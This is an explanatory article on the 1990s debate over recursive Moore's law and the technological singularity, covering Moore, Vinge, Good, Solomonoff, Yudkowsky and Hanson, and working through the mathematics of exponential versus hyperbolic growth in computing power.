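# Recursive Moore's Law and the technological singularity: the debate of the 1990s

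## What did Moore's law and the singularity mean in the 1990s?

In the 1990s debate about the future of computing, recursive Moore's law was the assumption that computer speed keeps doubling after a fixed amount of work by researchers who themselves run on computers. Computer speed had doubled at a fairly steady pace for decades through the work of human engineers. Some writers asked what would happen once computers as capable as people took over that work. If every doubling needs the same amount of thought, and each new generation of machines thinks twice as fast as the last, then each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and computing power grows without limit within a few years. Growth without limit by a finite date is called divergence, or a finite-time singularity. Critics replied that the amount of work per doubling might not stay fixed, and that research might not speed up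 as much as the machines doing it.

The argument drew on two ideas that were already popular, Moore's law and the technological singularity. Moore's law described a regularity in the manufacture of computer chips. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "technological singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Both terms had picked up several meanings, which caused some of the disagreement.

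### Moore's law and its versions

Gordon Moore was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of silicon chips, when he published *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965). An integrated circuit, or chip, is a set of electronic components built on one piece of silicon. At the time, laboratories could fit about 60 components on a chip, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015).

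Moore reasoned from the cost of making chips. According to Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, a chip's cost came from making and etching the silicon wafer, regardless of how many components the chip carried, so packing in more components made each one cheaper. But denser and larger circuits were more often ruined by random defects in the silicon, and past a certain point the spoiled chips cost more than the packing saved. The cost per component was therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components, and that number rose as manufacturing improved. Moore plotted five such points, which the Computer History Museum's *1965* dates to 1959 to 1964, and found that the number doubled every year. He forecast 65,000 components by 1975 by assuming ten more doublings.

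Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, examined what had produced the growth. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) he estimated that the number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning layouts that wasted less of the surface. Little waste remained to remove, and Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. The two-year figure proved right, but Mollick writes that the slowdown came almost at once, because a type of memory chip that Moore was counting on turned out to be too sensitive to natural radiation.

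The doubling every 18 months that most people quoted in the 1990s appears in neither of Moore's papers. That figure came from David House, an Intel executive, who combined the growing number of transistors with their growing speed to predict the performance of the whole chip. Moore insisted that he had never said 18 months, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed (Gordon E. Moore)*. The figure still described speed well. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* gives 1.5 years as the doubling time of personal computers' capacity between 1975 and 2009.

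The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, described processor speed in *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) as "doubling every 18 months or so", which was what people commonly meant by Moore's law. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he wrote that it was unclear exactly how the law was defined. The doubling time had been one year, then two, and seemed to be back near one. It was also unclear what was doubling, since Moore had counted components and other people meant speed. Bostrom thought this had mattered little so far, because density and speed had risen together. For the future, he proposed measuring computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, so that progress from sources other than smaller transistors would still count.

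The choice of doubling time makes a large difference. Over ten years, a quantity grows about a thousandfold if it doubles every year, about a hundredfold if it doubles every 18 months, and 32-fold if it doubles every two years.

Moore's law also differs from a law of physics because it influenced the people it described. Chip companies set their production goals by it, which is why Mollick calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy. He also regards it as a series of different laws that replaced one another as the industry changed, which made the prediction look more accurate than any single version was. The record therefore shows what human engineers achieved per calendar year, partly by working to a timetable, but not how fast non-human engineers would have progressed.

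### Kinds of growth and the subjective year

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, so the doubling time stays constant. Every version of Moore's law is exponential. In double exponential growth, the exponent grows exponentially. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast as the quantity rises that the quantity reaches infinity in a finite time. The table shows four quantities that all start at 1.

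| Year (t) | Linear: 1 + t | Exponential: 2^t | Double exponential: 2^(2^t − 1) | Hyperbolic: 6/(6 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | about 2 billion | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | about 9 billion billion | no finite value |

For the first five years, the hyperbolic quantity is the smallest of the four or tied with the linear one. It overtakes the double exponential only just before year 6, and at year 6 the formula breaks down because it requires dividing by zero. Hyperbolic growth differs from the other three in having such a date, and the speed of growth in any earlier year is a poor guide to it.

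A shrinking doubling time is not enough to make a quantity infinite at a finite date either. In the double exponential column, the first four doublings take about 12, 7, 5 and 4 months. The intervals keep shrinking, but so slowly that their sum has no upper limit, so the value is finite at every date. In the hyperbolic column, the doublings take 3 years, then 18 months, then 9 months, each half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the six years.

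World population once seemed to grow hyperbolically. Anders Sandberg notes in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010) that several authors fitted it to a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, but population stopped following the curve in the 1970s. Sandberg does not think this makes the models worthless. A hyperbolic curve can fit a quantity's growth for a long time and still stop applying before that date, when some factor the model left out becomes dominant.

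Participants in the debate also needed a unit for the work of researchers who do not think at human speed. The unit, a subjective year, is the amount of thinking a human does in a year. A mind running twice as fast as a human completes two subjective years in each calendar year, and a mind running a thousand times as fast completes a subjective year in under nine hours. Participants had specific machines in mind. Bostrom, for example, considered copying outstanding human brains into computers and running the copies faster.

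Calendar years and subjective years are the same length for human engineers, so the history of the chip industry fits a doubling every 18 calendar months and a doubling every 18 subjective months equally well. The two readings give different predictions only when the researchers speed up. On the calendar reading, growth stays exponential whoever does the research. Recursive Moore's law is the subjective reading, which predicts that growth will diverge.

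### When would the hardware arrive?

None of this could begin until there were human-equivalent computers, able to do a human researcher's work at human speed. People usually predicted when these would arrive by estimating the brain's computing power and extending Moore's law until machines matched it. Bostrom did this calculation twice.

His higher estimate counts signals between nerve cells. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with some 5,000 connections each. Each connection carries about 100 signals a second, and he allowed 5 bits per signal. Multiplying these figures gives 2.5 × 10^17 operations a second, which he rounded to 10^17. The lower estimate came from the roboticist Hans Moravec. He asked how much computing a robot's vision program needs to find edges in an image as well as the retina, a part of the nervous system whose job engineers could already reproduce. Scaled up to the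 whole brain, this came to 10^14 operations a second. The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and the difference depends on how much of the brain's activity is redundant.

The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Reaching Moravec's figure would take six more doublings, and Bostrom put that between 2004 and 2008, depending on whether a doubling takes 12 or 18 months. He gave 2015 or 2024 for the higher figure. These dates were for the world's fastest computer, and he allowed up to another decade before artificial intelligence researchers had such hardware to experiment with.

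Errors in estimating the brain's computing power have a fairly small effect on forecasts of this type. An estimate ten times too low delays the result by only three to five years, because computing power grows tenfold in a little over three doublings. A change in the trend itself would matter much more. Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. He expected the existing silicon technology to reach its physical limit around 2007, though he pointed out that the trend had already continued from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors. Another worry was that progress might slow when the industry's spending on chip research, which had grown to $20 to $30 billion a year, stopped growing.

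Bostrom thought that even a fast enough computer would need software to be intelligent, and he hoped to get that software by imitating the brain. This required the right learning rules, a suitable initial structure for the network, and plenty of sensory input. He thought cameras and microphones could easily supply the input. The structure was harder because nobody knew how much of it the genes fix in advance. The standard method for training artificial neural networks also became very slow on large ones.

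Vinge (1993), in the essay reprinted as *What is the Singularity?*, based his forecast of superhuman intelligence within thirty years largely on the hardware trend, and expected the software to be trickier and to come later. Five years later, he described how the forecast might fail. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why machines had never reached human level by citing "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a rule that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Under that rule, a thousandfold gain in speed adds a fixed step to what programs can do, so exponential progress in chips yields only linear progress in software. This was the failure that seemed most likely to Vinge, though he did not claim that the rule was true. He suggested watching for repeated disasters in large software projects as a sign of it.

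### Three claims under one word

Bostrom complained that "the singularity" meant different things to different authors, and sometimes to the same author on different occasions. In his comment for a 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, he separated three claims. Verticality is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that people will create superhuman artificial intelligence. Unpredictability is the claim that beyond some point in time nothing can be foreseen, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

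Some of these claims could be true without the others. Bostrom thought that molecular manufacturing, building products atom by atom, would make progress very fast by the standards of the day even without superintelligence. He doubted Unpredictability even if both other claims were true. He argued that a superintelligence would probably spread into space at a large fraction of the speed of light and that its makers would have a say in what it valued, so people could predict a good deal about its behavior. Vinge replied that he saw Verticality as just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. Sandberg later counted nine meanings of the term in the literature, though he agreed that most uses fall into Bostrom's three groups.

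Recursive Moore's law is an argument for an extreme form of Verticality. "Extremely fast" growth is compatible with every column of the table above except the linear one, provided the doubling time is short enough. Divergence is a much stronger claim, and evidence that machines will greatly speed up research does not establish it.

### The discussion of 1998

Much of the argument took place on the mailing list of the Extropians, a loose movement of people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits, including aging and death. In 1998 Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, tried to make the conversation more disciplined. He explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that talk about the singularity ranged so widely that it rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it.

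He invited 34 people, himself included, to write up to 1,500 words about Vinge's concept. By August 17, when he announced the discussion to the list in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998), 13 comments had come in. Vinge replied to each, and the list held an open debate from September 6 to 20.

Those who sent comments included Bostrom, Sandberg, Hanson, the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a defender of the recursive argument. Hanson had also invited I. J. Good, the statistician who had described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, as well as Moravec, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, and the economists Hal Varian and Brad DeLong, but none of them sent a comment. As a result, few specialists in growth took part in a debate that was largely about how fast an economy or a technology can grow.

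On the second day of the open debate, Hanson tried to define what was in dispute. He wrote that most people would accept that humanity's descendants might change beyond recognition over a billion years. Vinge was suggesting that this would happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson thought it reasonable of Vinge to allow that the transition might be slower, but he still wanted an analysis that supported a fast transition.

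## Did Vinge argue that computing power would become infinite?

Vinge did not argue that computing power would become infinite. He predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would appear, most likely by 2030, and that the world would then change very fast in ways people could not foresee. During the 1998 discussion he told three commenters that nothing in his idea had to become infinite. People thought otherwise partly because he had chosen a mathematical term, "singularity", and partly because his 1993 essay mentioned progress on ever-shorter time scales. Moravec later added to the confusion by publishing diverging equations with Vinge's name in the title.

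### Good's intelligence explosion

The recursive part of the argument is older than Vinge's work. In 1965 I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations.

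This reasoning explains how improvement could continue without people, but not how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. If each machine takes a year to design its successor and every successor is twice as good, ability grows exponentially. But if the first redesign adds 100 points to a machine that started at 100, the next adds 50, the next 25 and so on, the machines improve forever without reaching 300. Ability becomes infinite at a finite date only if the gains stay large and the design time shrinks fast enough.

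Good expected computer circuits to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but still thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would need to be "ultraparallel", carrying out a huge number of operations at once.

### The word "singularity"

Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, according to a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*. In January 1983 he published a 900-word article in the magazine Omni. He calls it his first "fling at the Singularity" in print in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the article, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a turning point that nobody could see past, which he compared to the "knotted space-time" at the center of a black hole.

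Vinge was describing a limit on foresight. He believed the singularity already troubled science-fiction writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. In his view, a writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. He gave Wired much the same explanation in 1995. In the excerpt that Elon University preserves, he says he calls the event a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

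The black hole was a risky comparison because general relativity predicts infinite density at its center. Other writers also shifted the meaning of "singularity" toward the speed of change. The dictionary quotes a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in which the singularity comes when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people.

For Vinge, the essential thing was that technology would create something smarter than human beings; acceleration alone was not enough. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation in the 1950s in which John von Neumann spoke of ever-accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann still had normal progress in mind.

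### The essay of 1993

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman.
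- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

The first three depend "in large part" on better hardware, so Vinge based his timetable on the hardware trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To keep his own forecast from being pushed back each year, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He still found that range reasonable when he added comments to the essay in 2003. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), which reprints the essay with those comments, he also wrote that the biological route depends on hardware too, though indirectly.

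Recursive Moore's law requires researchers who run on computers and therefore speed up whenever computers do. Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence through biology and closer connections to computers leave at least part of the thinking to human brains, which better chips do not speed up. He considered these routes important and thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier way to reach superhumanity than building a mind from nothing.

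In the essay, Vinge came closest to the recursive argument when he discussed Good's intelligence explosion. He credited Good with capturing "the essence of the runaway". He wrote that progress will be much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and he saw no reason why this progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale".

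This sentence is about intelligence, and Vinge attached no numbers to it. Shrinking intervals also don't always lead to infinity, as double exponential growth shows. Vinge also wrote of an "exponential runaway", and exponential growth never reaches infinity, though he may have been using "exponential" loosely.

Elsewhere in the essay he connected automated design to Moore's law. He also described an August 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the hardware might be too weak by a factor of ten billion.

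Vinge wrote that if that last group was right, there might never be a singularity. Hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the complex design work needed to keep up the trend. When Bostrom raised the possibility of molecular manufacturing without superintelligence in 1998, Vinge similarly expected that tools and design problems would then become so complex that overall progress would level off.

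Vinge thought that chip design was getting harder, and that engineers would eventually need automation just to keep Moore's law going. Recursive Moore's law assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work. If the work grows, faster researchers may only make up for the extra difficulty.

Vinge was also less interested in speed than the recursive argument would suggest. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast, and gave the example of a prisoner whose keepers think a million times more slowly. Such a mind would live through about 19,000 subjective years in a calendar week, and Vinge guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, however fast it ran, would add up to any human insight. He believed that considering the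 strong form would give the best guesses about the future, but recursive Moore's law on its own predicts only the weak form.

### Testing the simulation analogy

Vinge expected very fast change mainly because of an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Selection tests a new trait by letting creatures live or die with it, so the world "acts as its own simulator". Humans can ask "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection does. Vinge thought computers would run such simulations much faster than brains, so he expected the change from human to machine thought to be as radical as the change from animals to humans.

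The analogy gives some reason to expect a large jump, since one has happened before. But that is the only precedent, and it came from a change in method. Humans outpace evolution because they can foresee that a plan will fail and drop it before anyone tries it, not because they run natural selection faster. A computer that does what a brain does, only faster, is a different sort of improvement, so the factor of thousands cannot simply carry over. Vinge's fast machines would also need simulations accurate enough to replace real-world trials.

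Even if the factor did carry over, it would not make computing power infinite. Suppose human engineers double computer speed every 18 months, and machine researchers do all the same work a thousand times faster. Speed then doubles about every 13 hours and increases a thousandfold in under six days. This is still exponential growth, with a finite value on every date, although it would look like a vertical line on a graph marked in years.

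A growth equation would have to specify how the rate of progress depends on the computing power already available. Vinge's analogy includes only a typical speed for each of three processes, with human thought faster than evolution and machines faster still. It does not specify how the speed changes as the machines improve, which determines whether computing power diverges.

The analogy could also lead to infinity if there were endlessly many eras, each shorter than the last, but Vinge did not propose this. In 1998 he imagined "one or two phases" beyond the machine era and called even that "a frail and indefensible conjecture". He thought the speedup, compared with the human phase, would have the "appearance" of Verticality, Bostrom's name for extremely fast technological development. Both speeds in that comparison can be finite.

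### What Vinge said in 1998

In his replies to the commenters, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that creating superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would then lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Neither claim mentions computing power or a rate of growth. "Less understandable" is also milder than "completely unknowable", the phrase in the Wired interview.

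Vinge denied that computing power would become infinite in response to three people. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". An equation that runs to infinity can remain finite if it includes some form of drag, and Benford expected glitches and failures of power or support to provide it. Vinge thought it would be interesting to see how the resistance appeared, and agreed that his version did not imply that anything became "infinite".

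Vinge repeated the denial to the Australian writer Damien Broderick and explained what he liked about the term "singularity". He had borrowed it, by way of general relativity, to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. Peter McCluskey had complained that the word's mathematical connotations encouraged apocalyptic expectations, and he suggested "the transcendence" instead. Vinge liked the suggestion and conceded that the greatest weakness of "singularity" was probably the implication that something goes infinite, "which I certainly did not mean".

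Mathematicians do use the word "singularity" in this wider sense. The graph of a number's absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, where the slope jumps from −1 to 1. It has no single slope there, but neither its value nor its slope becomes infinite. Vinge (2005) made the same point in notes for a talk, describing a singularity as a place where "some regularity property is lost".

### Hard and soft takeoff

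Vinge treated the speed of the transition as a separate question. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the Extropians list on September 16, Vinge (1998) divided possible futures into no recognizable singularity, a hard takeoff (a very fast transition to superhuman intelligence) and a soft takeoff (a slow one). His later estimates of how long each takeoff would last varied. In his 2003 comments, a hard takeoff lasts a few hundred hours and a soft one lasts decades, perhaps more than a century. In his 2005 notes, a hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours, without obvious warning signs, and a soft one takes years.

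Even the fastest of these does not require infinite growth. If computing power doubled every three hours and twenty minutes, it would rise about a billionfold in 100 hours.

The message also included Vinge's ranking of scenarios as of September 15, from most to least probable:

1. A very hard takeoff with "fine-grained distribution", meaning one that arises from networks of very many small processors.
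2. No singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea that people and their machines are forming a single global organism. Vinge expected this to be a gentle takeoff.

He gave no probabilities, and he called betting on the matter "really foolish now". Still, his ranking shows how divided his expectations were. The scenario he ranked first was about as abrupt as any he had described, and the second was complete failure, along the lines of his "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". He also noted that some routes, such as advances in biotechnology, might be only indirectly connected with Moore's law.

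Vinge told the philosopher Max More, another of the commenters, that he thought the transition would be "superfast" but hoped for a slow one, which would be "ever so much safer". He worried most about an arms race in which two states each believed that the first to reach superintelligence would win.

### Hanson's complaint

In his own comment, Hanson had attacked both the claim that the future was unknowable and the claim that change would be fast. Vinge's replies mostly satisfied him on the first, and he then treated timing as the central issue. He took the simulation analogy to mean that the rate of progress rises with processor speed. Besides raising economic objections, Hanson (1998) noted in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* that even someone who accepted this would need to know how steeply the rate rises.

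Yudkowsky thought Vinge's view was correct but "too abstract to be analyzed for correctness or flaws". He wanted to add a specific model whose assumptions people could challenge. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, answered that Vinge had been meant to flesh out and defend his own claims. If Vinge would not, Hanson would be content with a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis.

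Hanson gave up his attempt after Vinge's message with the ranking, writing "O.K. Uncle" in a reply under the same title (1998). He had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept and an analysis behind it, but now concluded that Vinge just meant "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In Hanson's view, Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast change would follow, but they were not part of his concept, and he was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them".

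This was a little harsh, since Vinge had given the evolutionary analogy as his reason and had referred More to it. But Hanson was right that the analogy could not support a particular speed. He also had good reason to ask, because Vinge had written in his 1993 essay that the singularity would "probably occur faster than any technical revolution seen so far". Vinge used the exchange to explore scenarios. He had warned at the start of his replies that his conjectures were not consistent with one another, which made them hard to examine as a single theory.

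Moravec tried to supply the mathematics missing from Vinge's idea, which he at first took to mean infinite slope in finite time. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models computers as producing the knowledge that makes computers faster, and their speed becomes infinite on a definite date. By October 2003 Moravec accepted that Vinge had not meant an actual infinity, but that month he still titled his revised equations *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003).

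## How does a fixed doubling time in subjective years lead to infinity in four calendar years?

Suppose that researchers who run on computers need two subjective years of work to double computer speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before because the researchers then run twice as fast. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to four, so computing power becomes infinite after four calendar years. Eliezer Yudkowsky put the argument in this form in 1996. Ray Solomonoff had derived an infinity in 1985 from similar assumptions about the number of researchers and the money spent on them. Neither man believed that the infinity would actually occur.

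### Solomonoff's infinity point

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) describes the past and future of the field as seven milestones, A to G. Milestone A was the Dartmouth summer meeting of 1956, where modern AI research began. Milestone B, a general theory of problem solving, might be one to fifty years away, and Solomonoff considered it the main bottleneck. Five or ten years after B, there might be a machine that could usefully work on improving itself (C) and one that could learn from almost any English text (D). A few more years would bring E, a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in several fields. At F, machines would match the whole community of computer scientists, and at G they would exceed it many times over.

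The mathematics concerns the last stretch. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and Solomonoff assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial ones as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. He wrote this as two equations:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x is the amount of computing a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial scientists, scaled so that R = 1 buys the equivalent of the human community in one year at the starting price. The constant A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733, so that x doubles every four years while c stays at 1.

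According to the first equation, the community grows by however many machines the year's money buys. According to the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster percentage rate. Dividing one equation by the other removes time and gives c dc = (R/A) dx. Integrating that from the starting values shows how much computing a dollar buys at each size of community, and putting the result back into the first equation leaves a single equation for c:

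dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

When c is large, the c² term dominates. A community twice as large then grows four times as fast, so it takes half as long to double again. This is hyperbolic growth, and c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. Solomonoff calculated 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting spending to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, because nearly all the growth comes from the falling price of computing.

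To estimate a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985. At most several thousand people were responsible for progress in computer science, and he allowed ten thousand machines to match them. These would have cost $100 billion in 1985 and, after forty years of halving, $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts what he called the "infinity point" in about 2036.

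In his equations, most of the change comes very late. With R = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double. It reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9 years, six weeks before the singularity.

Solomonoff wrote that when infinities occur in science, they usually mean the equations stop being valid before that point. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. So far this had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see enough new ones coming for "several more orders of magnitude", but beyond that he had only faith based on past performance. He still thought a hundredfold increase in the community was very likely within the eleven years, which he counted as reaching milestone G. He compared the result to giving humanity a century of inventions, from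 the automobile to the laser, in a single year.

Even for this reduced claim, his equations require computing to become about 8,700 times cheaper in those eleven years if the community is to grow a hundredfold on $10 million a year. That would follow a thousandfold fall in cost over the previous forty years. The combined fall is almost seven orders of magnitude, and some of it would probably have had to come from technologies that nobody had yet discovered.

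In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff suspected that he had underestimated the cost of hardware equivalent to a brain by a factor of 3 to 10. If that cost halved every four years, the error would delay everything by 6 to 13 years. But he also thought he had overestimated, by at least the same factor, how large a machine would have to be to replace the community. While two scientists working separately get about twice as much done as one, he expected the parts of a single large machine to be far more productive together because they could share everything they knew in full detail.

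### Yudkowsky's three lines

In November 1996, Yudkowsky was arguing with Robin Hanson on the Extropians list about whether smarter machines would go on inventing still smarter ones without limit. Hanson had pointed out that this depends on how quickly the task gets harder, since smarter beings might still take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, replied that greater smartness was unnecessary and that "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". He argued in three lines that computer power doubles every two years, that it therefore doubles every two subjective years, and that it therefore becomes infinite four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence.

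Two days later, in *Sites* (1996), he announced a web essay with a longer version, "Staring Into the Singularity". Hanson quoted its core passage on the Extropians email list (1998). In it, a group of human-equivalent computers spends two years doubling computer speed. The next doubling also takes them two subjective years, "or 1 year in human terms", and the one after that takes six months. Six months later, computing power is infinite. Yudkowsky called this projection fairly pessimistic because the machines only became faster, while the quality of their thinking stayed the same.

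On the list, Michael Lorrey objected that Moore's law meant a doubling every 18 months. This brings infinity sooner, because the doubling times always add up to twice the first one. Yudkowsky (1996) used 18 months in *Nanotechnology*, a message he wrote later that month, and arrived at infinity after three years. He assumed that the brain performs 10^17 operations a second and existing computers 10^12. Closing that gap takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years, and three more years lead to his date of about 2025. The recursion determines how long the last stage takes but not when it begins, and in the version of the essay that Hanson quoted, computers reach human equivalence only around 2035.

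In the same message, Yudkowsky called his own argument "actually totally implausible". He wrote that it was too optimistic, because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world in four days, however regularly the bacteria double at first, and too pessimistic, because bacteria cannot think. By December 1 he was recommending the argument to other Extropians as an "attention-catcher" and the easiest one to understand. Damien Sullivan answered that it was also the easiest to doubt. He argued that the people most worth persuading would think about it, find the extension of Moore's law silly, and then distrust whatever came next. When Hanson attacked the argument in 1998, Yudkowsky again defended it only as an illustration.

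### Adding up the doublings

Each doubling takes half of the remaining calendar time. The first takes two of the four years, and the second takes one of the remaining two. After n doublings, 4(1 − 2^−n) years have passed and 4 × 2^−n years are left.

| Doublings completed | Speed (human = 1) | Subjective years worked | Calendar time taken by the latest doubling | Calendar time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
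| 0 | 1 | 0 | none | 4 years |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 34 hours | 34 hours |
| 20 | about 1 million | 40 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 60 | 0.1 second | 0.1 second |

After the tenth doubling, the researchers think about a thousand times faster than people. The next ten doublings require 20 subjective years of work, the same as the first ten, but they take 34 hours of calendar time instead of almost four years.

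Each doubling adds two subjective years, and subjective time has no upper limit, so the researchers can do any finite amount of work before the four calendar years are over. A century of work means 50 doublings, which they would complete about a ten-millionth of a second before the end. They would not notice any sudden change, because computer speed would still double every two years by their own clocks, and they would never reach the infinity.

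In this calculation the researchers work at one speed throughout a doubling and get faster machines only when it is complete. If they could use each small improvement immediately, their speed would rise smoothly. Call the speed S, with S = 1 for a human. A doubling every two subjective years means that S grows by (ln 2/2)S per subjective year. Since S subjective years fit into each calendar year, the growth per calendar year is S times as large:

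dS/dt = (ln 2/2) S²

If S = 1 at t = 0, then S = 1/(1 − t/T), which becomes infinite at t = T = 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years.

The smooth version ends about 13 months sooner than the stepwise one because the researchers benefit from part of each doubling while still working on the rest. Their first doubling takes 1.44 years instead of two, and later doublings shrink in the same proportion. If they got new machines twice per doubling, the total would be 3.4 years. The curve diverges however often they upgrade, and the frequency changes the date by about a year at most.

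Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, derived the same curve by tracking y, the total subjective time elapsed. If speed grows exponentially with research time, then it equals e^y in suitable units. Speed is also the rate at which subjective time passes per calendar year, so dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which becomes infinite at date C. Speed is therefore 1/(C − t), which Moravec had also found in 1999.

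### What has to be true

The arithmetic is correct, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the premises:

1. Every doubling of speed takes the same amount of research, measured in subjective years.
2. All of this research runs at the speed of the newest chips.
3. Everything else that goes into a new generation of chips, including experiments, factories and investment, speeds up just as much.
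4. No limit stops the doublings early.

Within a day of Yudkowsky's message, Hanson questioned the assumption that each doubling takes a constant amount of research. He wrote that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument to get from a doubling time of two years to one of two subjective years.

William Kitchen, another member of the list, tried to supply one. Human designers do not think faster when chips improve. If designers who think at a constant speed need two years per doubling, designers who speed up along with their chips should need two subjective years. But Kitchen thought this reasoning had a significant flaw, because computers were already speeding up the design of computers. Engineers relied on programs that laid out circuits, checked them against design rules and simulated their behavior. The number of designers had also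 grown considerably over the previous few decades. The doubling time had stayed about the same even though each doubling took increasing amounts of effective work. He therefore expected intelligent machines to produce a similar curve, "possibly with a shorter, but still constant" doubling time.

Kitchen's objection is serious, but growing difficulty does not always prevent divergence. Suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. Because the researchers are twice as fast each time, the intervals are 2 years, then 1.5, then 1.125 and so on, and they add up to eight years instead of four. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the extra speed only cancels the extra difficulty, and doublings come every two years forever, which would be Kitchen's constant doubling time. The argument therefore does not require constant effort per doubling, provided that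 the work grows less than twofold each time.

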